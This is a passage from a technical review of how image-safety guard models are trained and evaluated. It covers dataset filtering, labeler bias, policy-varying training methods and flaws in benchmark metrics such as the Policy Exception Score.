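Xu and colleagues built SafeVision's training set from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They first trained a small classifier on unsafe pictures they had collected by hand, and used it to sort LAION's images into SafeVision's ten categories, one of which is "safe". They then gave four VLMs each image and the definition of its category, and kept the image only if all four classified it as belonging there.

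Requiring all four VLMs to agree removes most of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the VLMs make errors independently and each wrongly accepts 20% of the misfiled images. All four would then accept only 0.16% of them. The rule also discards good images. If each VLM accepts 90% of the correctly filed images, only 66% of these would remain. The developers can accept that loss because they start with 400 million images.

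The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Two of the four VLMs belong to the same family, InternVL, and SafeVision's larger version is a further-trained copy of one of them. If the InternVL models share a misconception, only the other two models can catch it. The filter also removes a third of the images, and these tend to be the borderline ones on which the models disagree, so the guard trains mostly on obvious cases. Google's team, by contrast, sought out borderline images.

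The wording of the question also matters, because each VLM in the filter was given one proposed category and only had to agree with it. When Xu and colleagues later tested InternVL2.5-26B, one of the four VLMs, on held-out images from the same dataset, it had to choose from all ten categories. It recognized only 34% of the weapons and drugs images and 21% of the sexual ones. If these images passed the filter like the others, the model had already answered yes to every one. The labels may still be right, but because the question was leading, agreement among the four models is weaker evidence than it seems.

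Filtering web images also reproduces the web's proportions of each category. SafeVision's training set has 324,322 sexual pictures, 62% of the total, and only 250 of self-harm. In testing, SafeVision recognized 12 of 15 self-harm pictures, but 15 pictures are too few to show much about how well it handles the category.

#### Repeated cleaning

Xu and colleagues then cleaned the dataset in rounds. In each round they:

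1. train the guard on the current data
2. test it on held-out validation images and give its mistakes to GPT-4o
3. have GPT-4o extend the policy if the mistakes involve content that the policy doesn't define
4. have three VLMs and the guard itself vote again on each image under the new definitions, and drop images whose weighted vote is too low

The guard's vote counts for more as training goes on. Its weight is *w*√*n* in round *n*, where *w* is a constant, and the other three models share the rest equally. If *w* were 0.2, the guard would have 20% of the vote in round 1 and 40% in round 4, while each other model's share would fall from 27% to 20%. By the fourth round, the vote removed less than 1% of the data.

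The team used part of the dataset to compare the full procedure with versions that updated only the guard or only the policy. The table gives the accuracy after each round.

| Round | Policy only | Guard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 75.2% | 80.1% |

Revising the policy seems to help, since the version that updates both the policy and the guard is 4.9 points ahead of the guard-only version by the third round. But the procedure is partly circular, because the guard votes on which examples to keep and can gradually remove the ones that contradict it. If it has learned a category wrongly, it may remove correct examples of that category first.

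GPT-4o edits the policy's definitions until they fit the images, whereas an operator expects the guard to apply a policy as written. The editing gives the developers a clearer default policy and more consistent labels, but it isn't evidence that the guard would follow a policy someone else wrote.

#### Data or training method?

SafeVision's developers used a dataset with about 100 times as many samples as LlavaGuard's, and they also changed the training method. To separate the effects of these two changes, Xu and colleagues trained two models with different combinations of data and method.

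| Training | InternVL2.5-2B | LlavaGuard-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 68.9% |
| SafeVision's data, ordinary method | 63.1% | 85.7% |
| LlavaGuard's data, SafeVision's method | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| SafeVision's data and method | 91.8% | 93.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the method matters more than the data, which is true for InternVL. For LlavaGuard-13B, however, the new data added 17 points and the new method only 6, probably because the model had already been trained on LlavaGuard's data and gained little from training on it again.

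### Captions with the harmful details restored

Piao and colleagues collected about 100,000 web images with sexual, violent, illegal and other unsafe content, and first trained SafeGuard-VL to describe them, without any verdicts. They had noticed that general-purpose VLMs describe harmful pictures vaguely, and reasoned that a model should be able to name what is in a picture before judging it.

Two models write the captions. Qwen2.5-VL, the model to be trained as the guard, first describes the picture. For the photograph of the smoker, it might write "A man relaxes on a sofa with a small object in his hand." Gemma 27B, a more permissive model, then adds the missing details while keeping the sentence structure: "A man relaxes on a sofa with a lit cannabis joint in his hand." Because most of the wording is still Qwen's, training Qwen on these captions should disturb its other abilities less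 than training it on text in an unfamiliar style.

The ablation shows how much the rewriting contributes. "General ability" is the average score on four tests of ordinary image understanding.

| Training | F1 on UnsafeBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.71 | 56.92 |
| Captions without rewriting | 53.22 | 54.51 |
| Rewritten captions | 66.96 | 53.37 |
| Rewritten captions, then RL | 72.16 | 53.09 |

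Rewriting the captions raised F1 by almost 14 points and lowered general ability by about one point. The rise in F1 from 42 to 67 without any "safe" or "unsafe" labels suggests that much of the base model's trouble was in recognizing or naming harmful content. F1 on illegal activity rose from 38 to 73, but F1 on self-harm fell from 55 to 45 and recovered only after RL. UnsafeBench follows a single policy, so the ablation can't show whether better descriptions help a guard adapt to a different one.

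The prompt that Piao and colleagues gave Gemma tells it to delete anything unrelated to the violation, such as scenery and neutral objects, although they state that the rewriting only adds harmful details and leaves the neutral parts of the caption alone. These deletions could matter for a guard that takes a policy as input, because exemptions often depend on the surroundings. For example, a policy might allow a picture of an old revolver because it is in a museum display case, which Gemma could delete as neutral scenery. The prompt also tells Gemma to act as a content reviewer and list every harmful point, so Gemma may find harm in a picture that has none.

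#### Edited pictures

The same team tried mixing real and generated data. It took the unsafe pictures in LlavaGuard's training set and used an image editor to change only the offending part, for instance turning a weapon into a camera. Each unsafe picture then has a safe version with the same people, setting and light, so the guard can't rely on the general look of a scene.

RL on these pairs gave an average score of 49.4 on the team's five-policy test, compared with 45.6 for RL on LlavaGuard's original data. The base model scored 48.7 before RL, so training on the edited pairs raised its score by only 0.7 points, while training on the original data lowered it by 3.1. The team built the test with the same editing method, which should favor a guard trained on such pairs.

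### What a guard inherits from its labeler

Random labeling errors do limited damage. If Gemini mislabeled 5% of the pictures at random, ShieldGemma 2 would have no pattern to learn from the errors, and the correct labels would mostly outweigh them. Systematic errors are worse because they are consistent enough to learn. If Gemini labeled every toy gun as a dangerous weapon, ShieldGemma 2 would learn to do the same.

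Systematic labeling errors are hard to find when the same model labels both the training and test images. If that model wrongly labels toy guns as violations, a guard that flags them is scored as correct, and a better guard that allows them loses points. Human labelers can be just as systematic, as in LlavaGuard's data, where they appear to have read "promote" strictly. An operator can sometimes correct a bias the guard learned from its labels by stating the opposite rule in the policy, but only if the guard gives the policy text more weight than the learned bias.

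A guard trained on a model's labels can do better than that model. SafeVision scored 92% on its own test set, where InternVL2.5-26B scored 53%. The filter that produced its training labels combined a classifier with several VLMs and discarded doubtful cases, which may well give better labels than any one of those models. But the test labels came from the same filter, so these scores don't show how much better SafeVision is.

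### Relabeling a test set

Developers can borrow someone else's test set so that they don't test a guard only on their own pictures. The borrowed labels follow a different policy, so the developers must either have the guard apply that policy or relabel the pictures.

Google's team took the 603 UnsafeBench test images closest to its own three policies and relabeled them according to those policies. It used UnsafeBench's sexual and violence categories to test the policies with the same names. According to the text of *ShieldGemma 2*, the team used the self-harm category to test the dangerous content policy, but the caption to the example images names illegal activity instead.

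Many pictures changed from unsafe to safe, as expected from the wording of the two policies. OpenAI's rules, which UnsafeBench follows, forbid content about suicide or cutting, according to Xu and colleagues' summary. Google's danger policy forbids only content that "facilitates or encourages" such acts, so a picture of a scarred arm breaks OpenAI's rule but probably not Google's.

Google's team didn't report F1 for the danger and violence policies because so few violations of them remained. Instead, it reported the share of harmless pictures that each model correctly let through.

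| Model | Sexual content: F1 | Danger: harmless pictures passed | Violence: harmless pictures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 64.2 | 88.7% | 95.9% |
| Gemma 3, its base model | 50.4 | 93.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1 | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| LlavaGuard, Google's policies | 42.1 | 68.6% | 40.1% |
| LlavaGuard, its own policy | 37.8 | 27.3% | 13.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 did far better than the others on violence, but a guard that never flagged anything would score 100% in the last two columns. On danger, it raised more false alarms than its base model. Google's team points out that ShieldGemma 2 also caught every dangerous picture, while Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini caught 80%. With so few violations left, the difference could be one picture out of five.

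LlavaGuard's result in the bottom row should not count against it. Under its own policy, which forbids any content of people engaging in violence, it flagged 87% of the pictures that Google's labels treat as harmless for violence, and many of those pictures may violate that policy. When Google's team gave LlavaGuard Google's policy instead, the share fell to 60%. The different prompt format may explain some of the drop, but a drop is what we would expect if LlavaGuard's own policy had caused some of the flags.

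### Home advantage

SafeVision did worse on UnsafeBench than on its own developers' tests, and so did ShieldGemma 2 on sexual content. The developers' tests may inflate these scores, or UnsafeBench may simply be harder or have noisier labels. A fairer check is whether a guard's lead over a model with no connection to either test also shrinks on UnsafeBench.

SafeVision's accuracy fell from 92.0% on its own test set to 71.4% on UnsafeBench. GPT-4o's fell too, from 83.4% to 70.3%, so SafeVision's lead shrank from 8.6 points to 1.1. On LlavaGuard's test set, however, SafeVision led GPT-4o by almost 14 points, so its advantage isn't limited to images from its own pipeline.

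The effect is stronger for QwenGuard, a guard trained by SFT on LlavaGuard's data. Piao and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size. On LlavaGuard's test set, QwenGuard scored 84.6 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.1. On UnsafeBench, which has different pictures, labels and policy, QwenGuard's advantage almost disappeared, with scores of 43.6 and 41.7. The data can't be the only cause, because a model that Piao and colleagues trained on the same data with RL instead of SFT scored 62.4 on UnsafeBench.

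ShieldGemma 2 shows no such pattern on sexual content, the only policy with an F1 on both tests. Its F1 fell from 88.6 on Google's pictures to 64.2 on the relabeled ones, but GPT-4o mini's fell by almost as much and Gemma 3's by more, so the relabeled pictures are probably harder for every model. Those pictures came from outside Google, but the policy and labels were Google's, so they are only a partial test of independence.

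### Do real and generated pictures teach the same thing?

LlavaGuard was trained on photographs and web images, but operators also use guards to check the output of image generators. Qu and colleagues found that older classifiers trained only on real pictures did worse on generated ones. Generated pictures often show harmful content in an artistic style, and many are grids of smaller pictures. They also tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones.

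Qu and colleagues' human annotators also had trouble with the generated pictures, marking 29% of them as impossible to judge, compared with 13% of the real ones. The generated pictures came from Lexica, a gallery of images from Stable Diffusion and similar models, and newer generators probably leave fewer flaws. The problem might still persist because, according to *T2ISafety* (2025), which presents a safety test for image generators, generated images are far more varied than real ones, so it is harder to build a reliable evaluator for them.

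As a remedy, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM LLaVA on UnsafeBench's real pictures and its many generated ones. The resulting classifier, PerspectiveVision, did best overall on five outside datasets. This supports mixed training data but doesn't isolate its effect, because PerspectiveVision also differed from the older classifiers in its base model and categories.

SafeVision offers some evidence that a VLM can transfer from real pictures to generated ones. Its main training images come from LAION-400M, which dates from 2021, before generators like Stable Diffusion became widely available. Xu and colleagues built and hand-labeled a second test set of 2,863 pictures, of which 2,213 are generated, some by much newer models such as Flux. SafeVision classified 91.3% of the whole set correctly. Even if all its mistakes were on generated pictures, it would still have classified 89% of those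 correctly. The guard may have done better on the real pictures, but any gap must be modest.

Guards can also disagree about generated pictures. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four guards on a large set of generated pictures meant for training an image generator: LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision and the filter shipped with Stable Diffusion. While 14.7% of the pictures were flagged by at least one guard, LlavaGuard flagged only 1.2%, so it passed most of the pictures that another guard flagged. The guards follow different policies and would disagree somewhat about any pictures, so these results don't show that they disagree more about generated pictures than about photographs. Still, SafeVision's filter requires four models to agree, so applying it to generated pictures could discard many unsafe examples.

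A cleaner experiment would train the same guard on photographs only, on generated pictures only and on both, with equal numbers of images and the same labeler. Google's team had the data for this, with 120,000 web images and about 30,000 generated ones, all labeled by Gemini. But its ablation removed only the borderline examples, so it is unknown whether the other generated pictures made ShieldGemma 2 better at judging photographs.

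## How guards are trained to change their verdict with the policy

### The fixed-label shortcut

Suppose developers train a guard on 10,000 pictures, each with one label, and put the same policy in every prompt. The photograph of the smoker is always labeled "unsafe", and a photograph of a mountain lake is always labeled "safe". Because the policy never changes, the guard can get every training example right by looking only at the picture. The developers want *f*(*x*, *P*), but *f*(*x*) fits their data equally well and is probably easier to learn.

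Varying the policy text during training doesn't teach a guard to follow the policy unless the labels vary too. If developers paired a photograph of a smoker with ten different policies and labeled it "unsafe" every time, they would teach the guard to ignore the policy.

Piao and colleagues produced an extreme case of this. They fine-tuned a general-purpose VLM on the most permissive of their five policies, under which every picture is safe. The guard scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four, because it answered "safe" regardless of the picture and so caught no violations.

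QwenGuard, which was trained on LlavaGuard's data, is a milder case. Piao's team showed it a picture of an old revolver in what looks like a museum display, with a policy that allows pictures of guns in museum exhibits. QwenGuard rated the picture unsafe and cited a ban on promoting weapons, which sounds more like its training policy than the one in the prompt. This is a single example, but text guards have the same problem. Liu, Baldini and colleagues found that guards such as Llama Guard and the original ShieldGemma overfit to the policies they were trained on, even though their training prompts included the policy definitions (*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, 2026).

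To remove the shortcut, developers need training data in which the correct verdict depends on the policy.

### Exemptions that turn unsafe into safe

Helff and colleagues made such data for LlavaGuard by exempting categories. They took a picture that breaks the default policy, declared the violated category "non-violating" in the prompt, and changed the label from unsafe to safe. They also added samples in which the prompt exempts up to three other categories, chosen at random, and the violated one stays in force. The photograph of the smoker could then appear in training like this:

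| Policy in the prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Default | Unsafe |
| Default, with weapons and drugs exempted | Safe |
| Default, with sexual content and animal cruelty exempted | Unsafe |

The last row includes irrelevant exemptions so that the guard has to check whether the exempted category is the one the picture violates. Without them, the guard could learn to answer "safe" whenever the prompt contains the word "non-violating".

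The new labels follow from the old ones, but the rationales have to change, because the one for the exempted photograph has to include the reason it is allowed. The team had a model write the rationales and gave it the correct rating, the category and any exemptions. When given only the picture and the policy, the model often wrote rationales that ignored the policy.

A guard trained with exemptions can still get every sample described above right without reading the lists of what each category forbids and allows. It only has to decide whether the picture breaks the default policy and in which category, then check whether the prompt exempts that category. QwenGuard's mistake with the revolver is consistent with this shortcut, because the policy in that test allowed weapons in a particular setting rather than exempting the whole category.

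The exemptions also can only change a picture's label from unsafe to safe. A photograph that the default policy allows is therefore labeled safe in every sample where it appears, so the guard can ignore the policy for it. An operator who wants to forbid recognizable faces needs the opposite change, which the guard was never trained to make. Helff's team couldn't have created examples of this change by the same method, because the existing labels don't record whether a face is recognizable.

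### Six questions about each picture

Xu and colleagues describe a different kind of overfitting. Every sample in LlavaGuard's training data has one question and answer in the same form. Xu and colleagues argue that this repetition makes a model lose its general understanding of images, so it follows the policy less well.

SafeVision generated six question-answer pairs for every picture. The pairs train the model to analyze harmful content, follow a policy, and name the unsafe category with more or less guidance. For a photograph of a person smoking, one question might ask what the person is doing, another might define the weapons and drugs category and ask whether the picture fits it, and a third might ask which of the ten categories applies.

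QwenGuard shows that the worry is reasonable. Piao and colleagues gave it a street scene and a multiple-choice question about the number of incoming cars, and told it to answer with one letter. It wrote a safety review of the picture instead. It averaged 36 on the four tests of general ability, compared with 57 for Qwen2.5-7B. A guard that can't follow an instruction to answer with one letter seems unlikely to follow an unfamiliar policy.

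But a picture paired with several questions may still have only one verdict. If all six answers put the smoker in the weapons and drugs category, the guard can get them right from the picture alone. The method may preserve abilities that a guard needs to follow a new policy, but it doesn't force the guard to use them.

#### Giving the verdict more weight

When a guard writes an explanation, most of its answer describes the picture and would be much the same under any policy. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally, so the few tokens that depend on the policy have little influence on training. In a 60-token answer, for example, three tokens for the verdict and category would carry 5% of the total weight. Multiplying their weight by ten would raise that share to about a third.

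Xu et al. use a weighted loss of this kind, and SingGuard sets separate weights for the opening verdict, the reasoning and the final category. The extra weight makes the guard learn its labels more thoroughly, but if those labels never change with the policy, it also reinforces the shortcut of ignoring the policy.

SafeVision also represents each category name as a single token, where previously each name took several. Together with similar changes to the markers that structure the answer, this cut training time by 19% and raised accuracy by 1.3%. If an operator later adds a category to the policy, its name will have no token of its own, so the guard may treat it differently from the names it was trained on.

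### Rewarding the right verdict

SafeGuard-VL's first training stage taught it to describe unsafe pictures without judging them. In the second stage, Piao and colleagues gave it pictures with policies and used RL to reward correct verdicts. They reused LlavaGuard's training set, so any cases in the data where a picture's verdict changes with the policy came from LlavaGuard's exemptions.

The RL method is called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" here is the RL term for the model being trained and has nothing to do with safety rules. For each picture and safety policy, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. The method then compares each reward with the group's average:

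advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers about the smoker under the children's app's policy. Six are "unsafe" and earn a reward of 1, and two are "safe" and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight answers were the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the example, even if all eight were wrong.

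GRPO doesn't remove the fixed-label shortcut, because a guard that ignores the policy still earns the full reward if each picture has the same label in every example. The case for RL is that it should disturb the model's other abilities less than SFT does, because the model learns from its own answers instead of copying someone else's.

Piao's team compared the two methods by training the same model on one policy at a time and testing it on all five. The scores are F1, except for policy 1, which is scored by accuracy because no picture is unsafe under it.

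| Training | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| SFT on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on policy 1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| SFT on policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| RL on policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

RL on policy 1 avoided the collapse, but accuracy rose by only three points even on policy 1. This may be because a model trained with GRPO learns from a prompt only when its sampled answers earn different rewards. If the model was wrongly confident that a picture was unsafe, all its answers would have been wrong, and it would have had nothing to learn from.

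The results for policy 5 don't favor RL either. After SFT on policy 5, scores on the two most permissive policies fell by only seven points and one point, about the same as after RL, though Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe. SFT also raised the score on policy 5 by 14 points, while RL raised it by less than three. The test has only about 60 pairs of pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

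RL looks better on LlavaGuard's full training set, which has more varied examples. Training on it with RL lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average over the five policies by only three points, whereas QwenGuard, trained on the same data with SFT, scored 16 points below Qwen2.5-7B. RL also left the average on the general tests at 57. RL therefore seems to have avoided most of the damage that SFT did, but it didn't make the model better at following the five policies.

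### Rules edited in both directions

According to *SingGuard*, guards learn to connect the surface content of an example with a fixed label, so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change their judgment. The paper addresses this by changing the rules in many ways and working out the correct label again each time.

Some of the changes affect only how the policy looks. The rules can appear as full text, summaries or bare titles, with numbers or letters. The guard may also receive the full list of rules, part of it, a single rule, or several rules merged into one short description. These variations prevent the guard from relying on a familiar title or position. Leaving out a rule can also change the verdict.

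Other changes alter what a rule means. The developers widen or narrow its scope, add exemptions, require different evidence or intent, or change which rule takes priority. For a rule that forbids pictures of people using drugs, the edits might look like this:

| Edit to the rule | Picture | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt health education | Clinic poster showing an injection of heroin | Unsafe | Safe |
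| Narrow it to hard drugs | Adult smoking cannabis | Unsafe | Safe |
| Widen it to include drug equipment | Empty pipe on a table | Safe | Unsafe |
| Widen it to include drug equipment | Mountain lake | Safe | Safe |
| Exempt health education | Party guests snorting cocaine | Unsafe | Unsafe |

LlavaGuard's exemptions can't supply examples like the third row. The last two rows serve the same purpose as LlavaGuard's irrelevant exemptions. If every edit in training reversed the verdict, the guard could learn to reverse its usual answer whenever a rule looked unfamiliar.

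The developers also add rules on subjects outside the guard's usual categories. A language model proposes a general rule from an example, such as a ban on certain behavior in sports or on certain kinds of financial advice, along with the verdict it should produce. Other models check that the rule is clear, new, general enough and relevant to the example. The training data includes rules that don't match the content as well as rules that do, because otherwise the guard could learn to answer "unsafe" whenever it sees an unfamiliar rule.

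Models decide most of these labels, and their mistakes matter more here than in ordinary data. On a set of examples labeled by people, the models that labeled SingGuard's ordinary data chose correctly between safe and unsafe more than 90% of the time. Judging examples against an edited rule is probably harder, because a model may fall back on the rule's original meaning, which is the habit the training is supposed to break. A final check discards examples whose label doesn't agree with the edited rule, but if models do this check, they may have the same habit.

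Liu and colleagues took a similar approach to text, altering the policies in several ways during training. Their 1-billion-parameter guard matched or outperformed existing 8-billion-parameter guards on policies it hadn't seen. This supports the general idea, though a text guard doesn't have to find the relevant details in a picture.

#### Letting the guard change its mind

In SingGuard's slow mode, the reasoning is meant to be able to overturn the opening "safe" or "unsafe". SingGuard reports that after supervised fine-tuning, this first word could have too much influence, so that the reasoning only justified it. This matters most when an edited rule requires an unusual verdict, because the guard's first verdict is then likely to be wrong.

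They therefore added a stage of RL with a variant of GRPO, mainly on difficult examples such as edited rules and borderline cases. A correct final verdict contributes 0.8 to the reward and the correct rule contributes 0.2, so a guard that correctly identifies a violation but cites the wrong rule still gets most of the reward. Training neither rewards nor penalizes the first word. If the guard begins with "safe", checks the rules and correctly ends with "unsafe", training reinforces the reasoning and the final answer but not the mistaken first word.

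The 2-billion-parameter version still did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, especially on new rules and exemptions. To narrow the gap, the developers had the small model write answers. At each step in those answers, they computed the large model's probabilities for every possible next token and trained the small model to match them. Because the small model practiced on its own answers, including the bad ones, it could learn to recover from its typical mistakes.

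### Matched pairs

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. The second stage deals with the shortcut more directly than any of the methods above, using pairs of examples that show the same picture under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. A guard that looks only at the picture must give both examples the same verdict, so it gets exactly one wrong.

Some training pairs keep the picture the same and change the policy. Piao's team did the reverse, keeping the policy the same and editing a detail of the picture, such as turning a weapon into a camera. Their pairs teach a guard to look closely at the picture, but they can't teach it to read the policy, because both pictures are judged under the same policy.

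#### Labels from a checklist

To make pairs in large numbers, developers need to know the correct verdict for a picture under many policies. Song's team labeled facts about each picture instead of verdicts. Three VLMs answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it shows cannabis, a real weapon or a recognizable face, and the majority decided each answer. The team wrote every policy as a rule that a computer can apply to these answers to get the verdict.

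For example, the street-map privacy policy blocks a picture if it shows a recognizable face, a license plate, an identity document or bank card, or somebody's contact details. The social media privacy policy blocks only identity documents or bank cards and contact details. If the smoker's photograph is marked "yes" for a recognizable face and "no" for the other three items, it is unsafe under the street-map policy and safe under the social media one. Nobody has to label the photograph again, which avoids the difficulty that limited LlavaGuard to exemptions.

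The method works only for policies that the checklist covers. A new rule against pictures of gambling would need a new question, and the models would have to answer it for every picture. A wrong answer on the checklist can also produce wrong labels under several policies.

#### First stage: shuffled policies

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, each with one picture and a set of seven policies. In two thirds of the examples, the verdict depends on which policies are in the set. The rest use pictures that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

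In every example, the team shuffles the order of the policies and the numbers that identify them. If the drug policy were always third with the number 03, the guard could learn to write "true | 03" whenever an image showed drugs. After shuffling, the drug policy might be sixth with the number 05, so the guard has to find it in the prompt to know that the correct answer is "true | 05".

Shuffling makes the guard look up the number in the policy, but it doesn't change whether the correct answer starts with "true" or "false". The guard could still choose that word from the picture alone and use the policy only for the number. The examples where the policy decides the verdict make this harder, but the 3,000 examples use 1,703 different pictures, so at least 400 pictures appear only once. The guard is never trained on those pictures with a second policy that reverses the verdict.

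#### Second stage: the pair loss

The second stage uses 1,908 pairs. To build them, Song and colleagues wrote 14 more policies, two for each category, and reworded each in several ways. One of the new nudity policies is for dating apps and allows swimwear, while the other is for museum archives and forbids it. A photograph of someone in a bikini could therefore form a pair, if none of the other six policies in the dating app's bundle blocks it.

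The guard still learns to write the correct answer to each example, as in ordinary SFT. The team adds a further penalty, the pair loss, which looks at both examples together:

pair loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(unsafe | blocking policy) − *s*(unsafe | passing policy)])

Here *s* is the guard's score for the answer "unsafe", and *m* is the margin by which the score should be higher under the blocking policy. The loss is zero once the gap between the two scores reaches *m*. The table shows worked examples with invented scores for the bikini photograph and *m* = 2.

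| Behavior of the guard | Score under museum policy | Score under dating app policy | Gap | Pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leans toward "unsafe" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Always leans toward "safe" | −3 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Responds weakly to the policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds strongly to the policy | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gets the policies the wrong way round | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

A guard that ignores the policy gives an image the same score under both policies, so its loss is *m* whatever that score is. Making the guard stricter or more lenient overall doesn't reduce the loss, because both scores move by the same amount. It can reduce the loss only by responding to the difference between the policies.

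The pair loss isn't enough without ordinary training. Scores of 5 and 2 would satisfy the margin, but a guard that flagged every score above zero would answer "unsafe" under both policies. Song's team therefore keeps the ordinary loss and adds two smaller terms, one to separate "true" from "false" in each example and one to get the category number right. Performance changed only slightly when the team varied the weights of the pair loss and the two extra terms.

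Ordinary SFT on matched pairs already penalizes a guard that ignores the policy. The pair loss is still needed, plausibly because ordinary SFT pushes the two scores by unequal amounts. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 under both policies. The push on each score is proportional to the probability of the wrong answer, so the score under the museum policy is pushed up by 0.1 and the score under the dating app policy is pushed down by 0.9. Much of the effect may be to make the guard more lenient toward the picture under any policy. The pair loss pushes the two scores apart by equal amounts, so it doesn't favor leniency or strictness.

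#### What each stage adds

Song and colleagues tested the guards on policies from the first stage and on 12 policies that appeared in neither stage. The table shows the average F1 over the two tests.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage without shuffling | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| First stage with shuffling | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Both stages, with the pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |

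Shuffling raised the larger model's F1 by 7.2 points overall, but it lowered the model's Policy Shift Score (PSS) on the held-out policies by 9.7 points. PSS gives credit only when a guard judges both sides of a policy flip correctly, so the drop means the model got worse at changing its verdict when an unfamiliar policy required it. This would be expected if shuffling mainly taught the model to look up the right number.

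The pair loss made a much larger difference. The second stage raised the larger model's F1 from 72.9 to 76.9 with the pair loss, but training on the same 3,816 examples without it lowered F1 to 59.2. More data with correct labels therefore can't explain the improvement.

The size of that drop is surprising, since the second stage passes over the data only once and changes the model in much smaller steps than the first. F1 can fall a long way if a guard answers "unsafe" less often, so the model may not have lost its ability to judge pictures. A different threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1.

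The second stage also affected familiar and unfamiliar policies differently, as the PSS figures show:

| Model and training | PSS, first-stage policies | PSS, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, first stage | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| 3B, both stages | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| 7B, first stage | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| 7B, both stages | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The larger model gained 13 points on the held-out policies and lost 9 on the ones it was trained on. That helps an operator who expects to write new policies but hurts one whose policy closely resembles those in the first stage. The smaller model didn't improve on held-out policies at all. It may lack the capacity to learn a general skill from so few pairs, which would fit the trouble SingGuard's smaller version had with new rules.

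Part of the larger model's gain only made up for the harm done by shuffling. Without shuffling, its PSS on held-out policies was already about 67 after the first stage, so the full procedure finished only three points ahead of ordinary SFT on this measure. Song's team calculated its error bars by testing the same trained guard several times, not by retraining it, so the three-point difference could be chance. The ablations don't include pair training on a model that skipped the shuffling, which might have done even better on held-out policies. That experiment would need little compute, since the second stage took the larger model 41 minutes on four A100 chips.

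## How to test whether a guard reads the policy

In a test with a single policy, each picture has only one correct verdict, so a guard can get every case right without reading the policy. Adding a second policy may not help much. If a test has 100 pictures and two policies that disagree about only ten of them, a guard that looks only at the picture can get 190 of the 200 verdicts (95%) right. It would still be wrong in half of the cases where the policies disagree.

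A better test focuses on pictures whose correct verdict depends on the policy and gives a low score to any guard that never changes its answer. Three public tests include such pictures, but two of them can still reward a guard that gives the same answer every time.

### Policy Exception Score

LlavaGuard's test set includes exemption cases, in which a picture breaks the default policy but the prompt declares the violated category allowed. The Policy Exception Rate (PER) is the share of these cases that a guard gets right:

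PER = correct verdicts on exemption cases / all exemption cases

Helff and colleagues combine PER with balanced accuracy in the Policy Exception Score (PES). They use the harmonic mean, so a guard needs to do reasonably well on both:

PES = 2 × PER × balanced accuracy / (PER + balanced accuracy)

The weakness of PES is that the correct verdict in every exemption case is "safe". A guard that calls every picture safe has a PER of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, which gives it a PES of 66.7.

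Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta built to check conversations about images, had a balanced accuracy of 50.28%, and its reported scores imply that it flagged only two of the 824 test samples. Its PES was 66.92, which by the formula requires a PER of 100%, so the guard got every exemption case right because it flagged almost nothing.

ImageGuard, a guard built for the T2ISafety benchmark, had a much higher balanced accuracy (70.98%) but a PES of only 27.0, which implies a PER of 16.7%. It also missed 16.7% of ordinary unsafe pictures. We would expect these two rates to match if a guard ignores exemptions, because it would pass an exempted picture only if it would have missed the violation anyway.

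PER is therefore more informative when read alongside the share of unsafe pictures the guard misses. The PER figures in this table are calculated from the reported PES and balanced accuracy.

| Guard | Unsafe pictures missed | PER | PES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 100% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 99.4% | 100% | 66.9 |
| Llava 7B | 70.8% | 72.2% | 66.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 54.8% | 54.8% | 60.2 |
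| ImageGuard | 16.7% | 16.7% | 27.0 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 8.6% | 88.9% | 89.9 |

OpenAI's tool takes no policy from the user, and its two percentages match exactly. Llava, LlavaGuard's base model, passed barely more exempted pictures than it would have missed anyway, so its failure to adjust goes well beyond a few examples. Only LlavaGuard has a large gap between the two percentages, at 80 points. This pattern is not visible in the PES scores, which rank Llama Guard 3 Vision far above ImageGuard, although neither shows any sign of using the exemptions and ImageGuard catches many more unsafe pictures.

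Helff's team also tested ImageGuard with its own default policy instead of LlavaGuard's. Its balanced accuracy changed by about one point, which is further evidence that the policy text has little effect on ImageGuard.

Even a real gap between the two percentages covers only exemptions, the easiest kind of policy change.

### SafeEditBench

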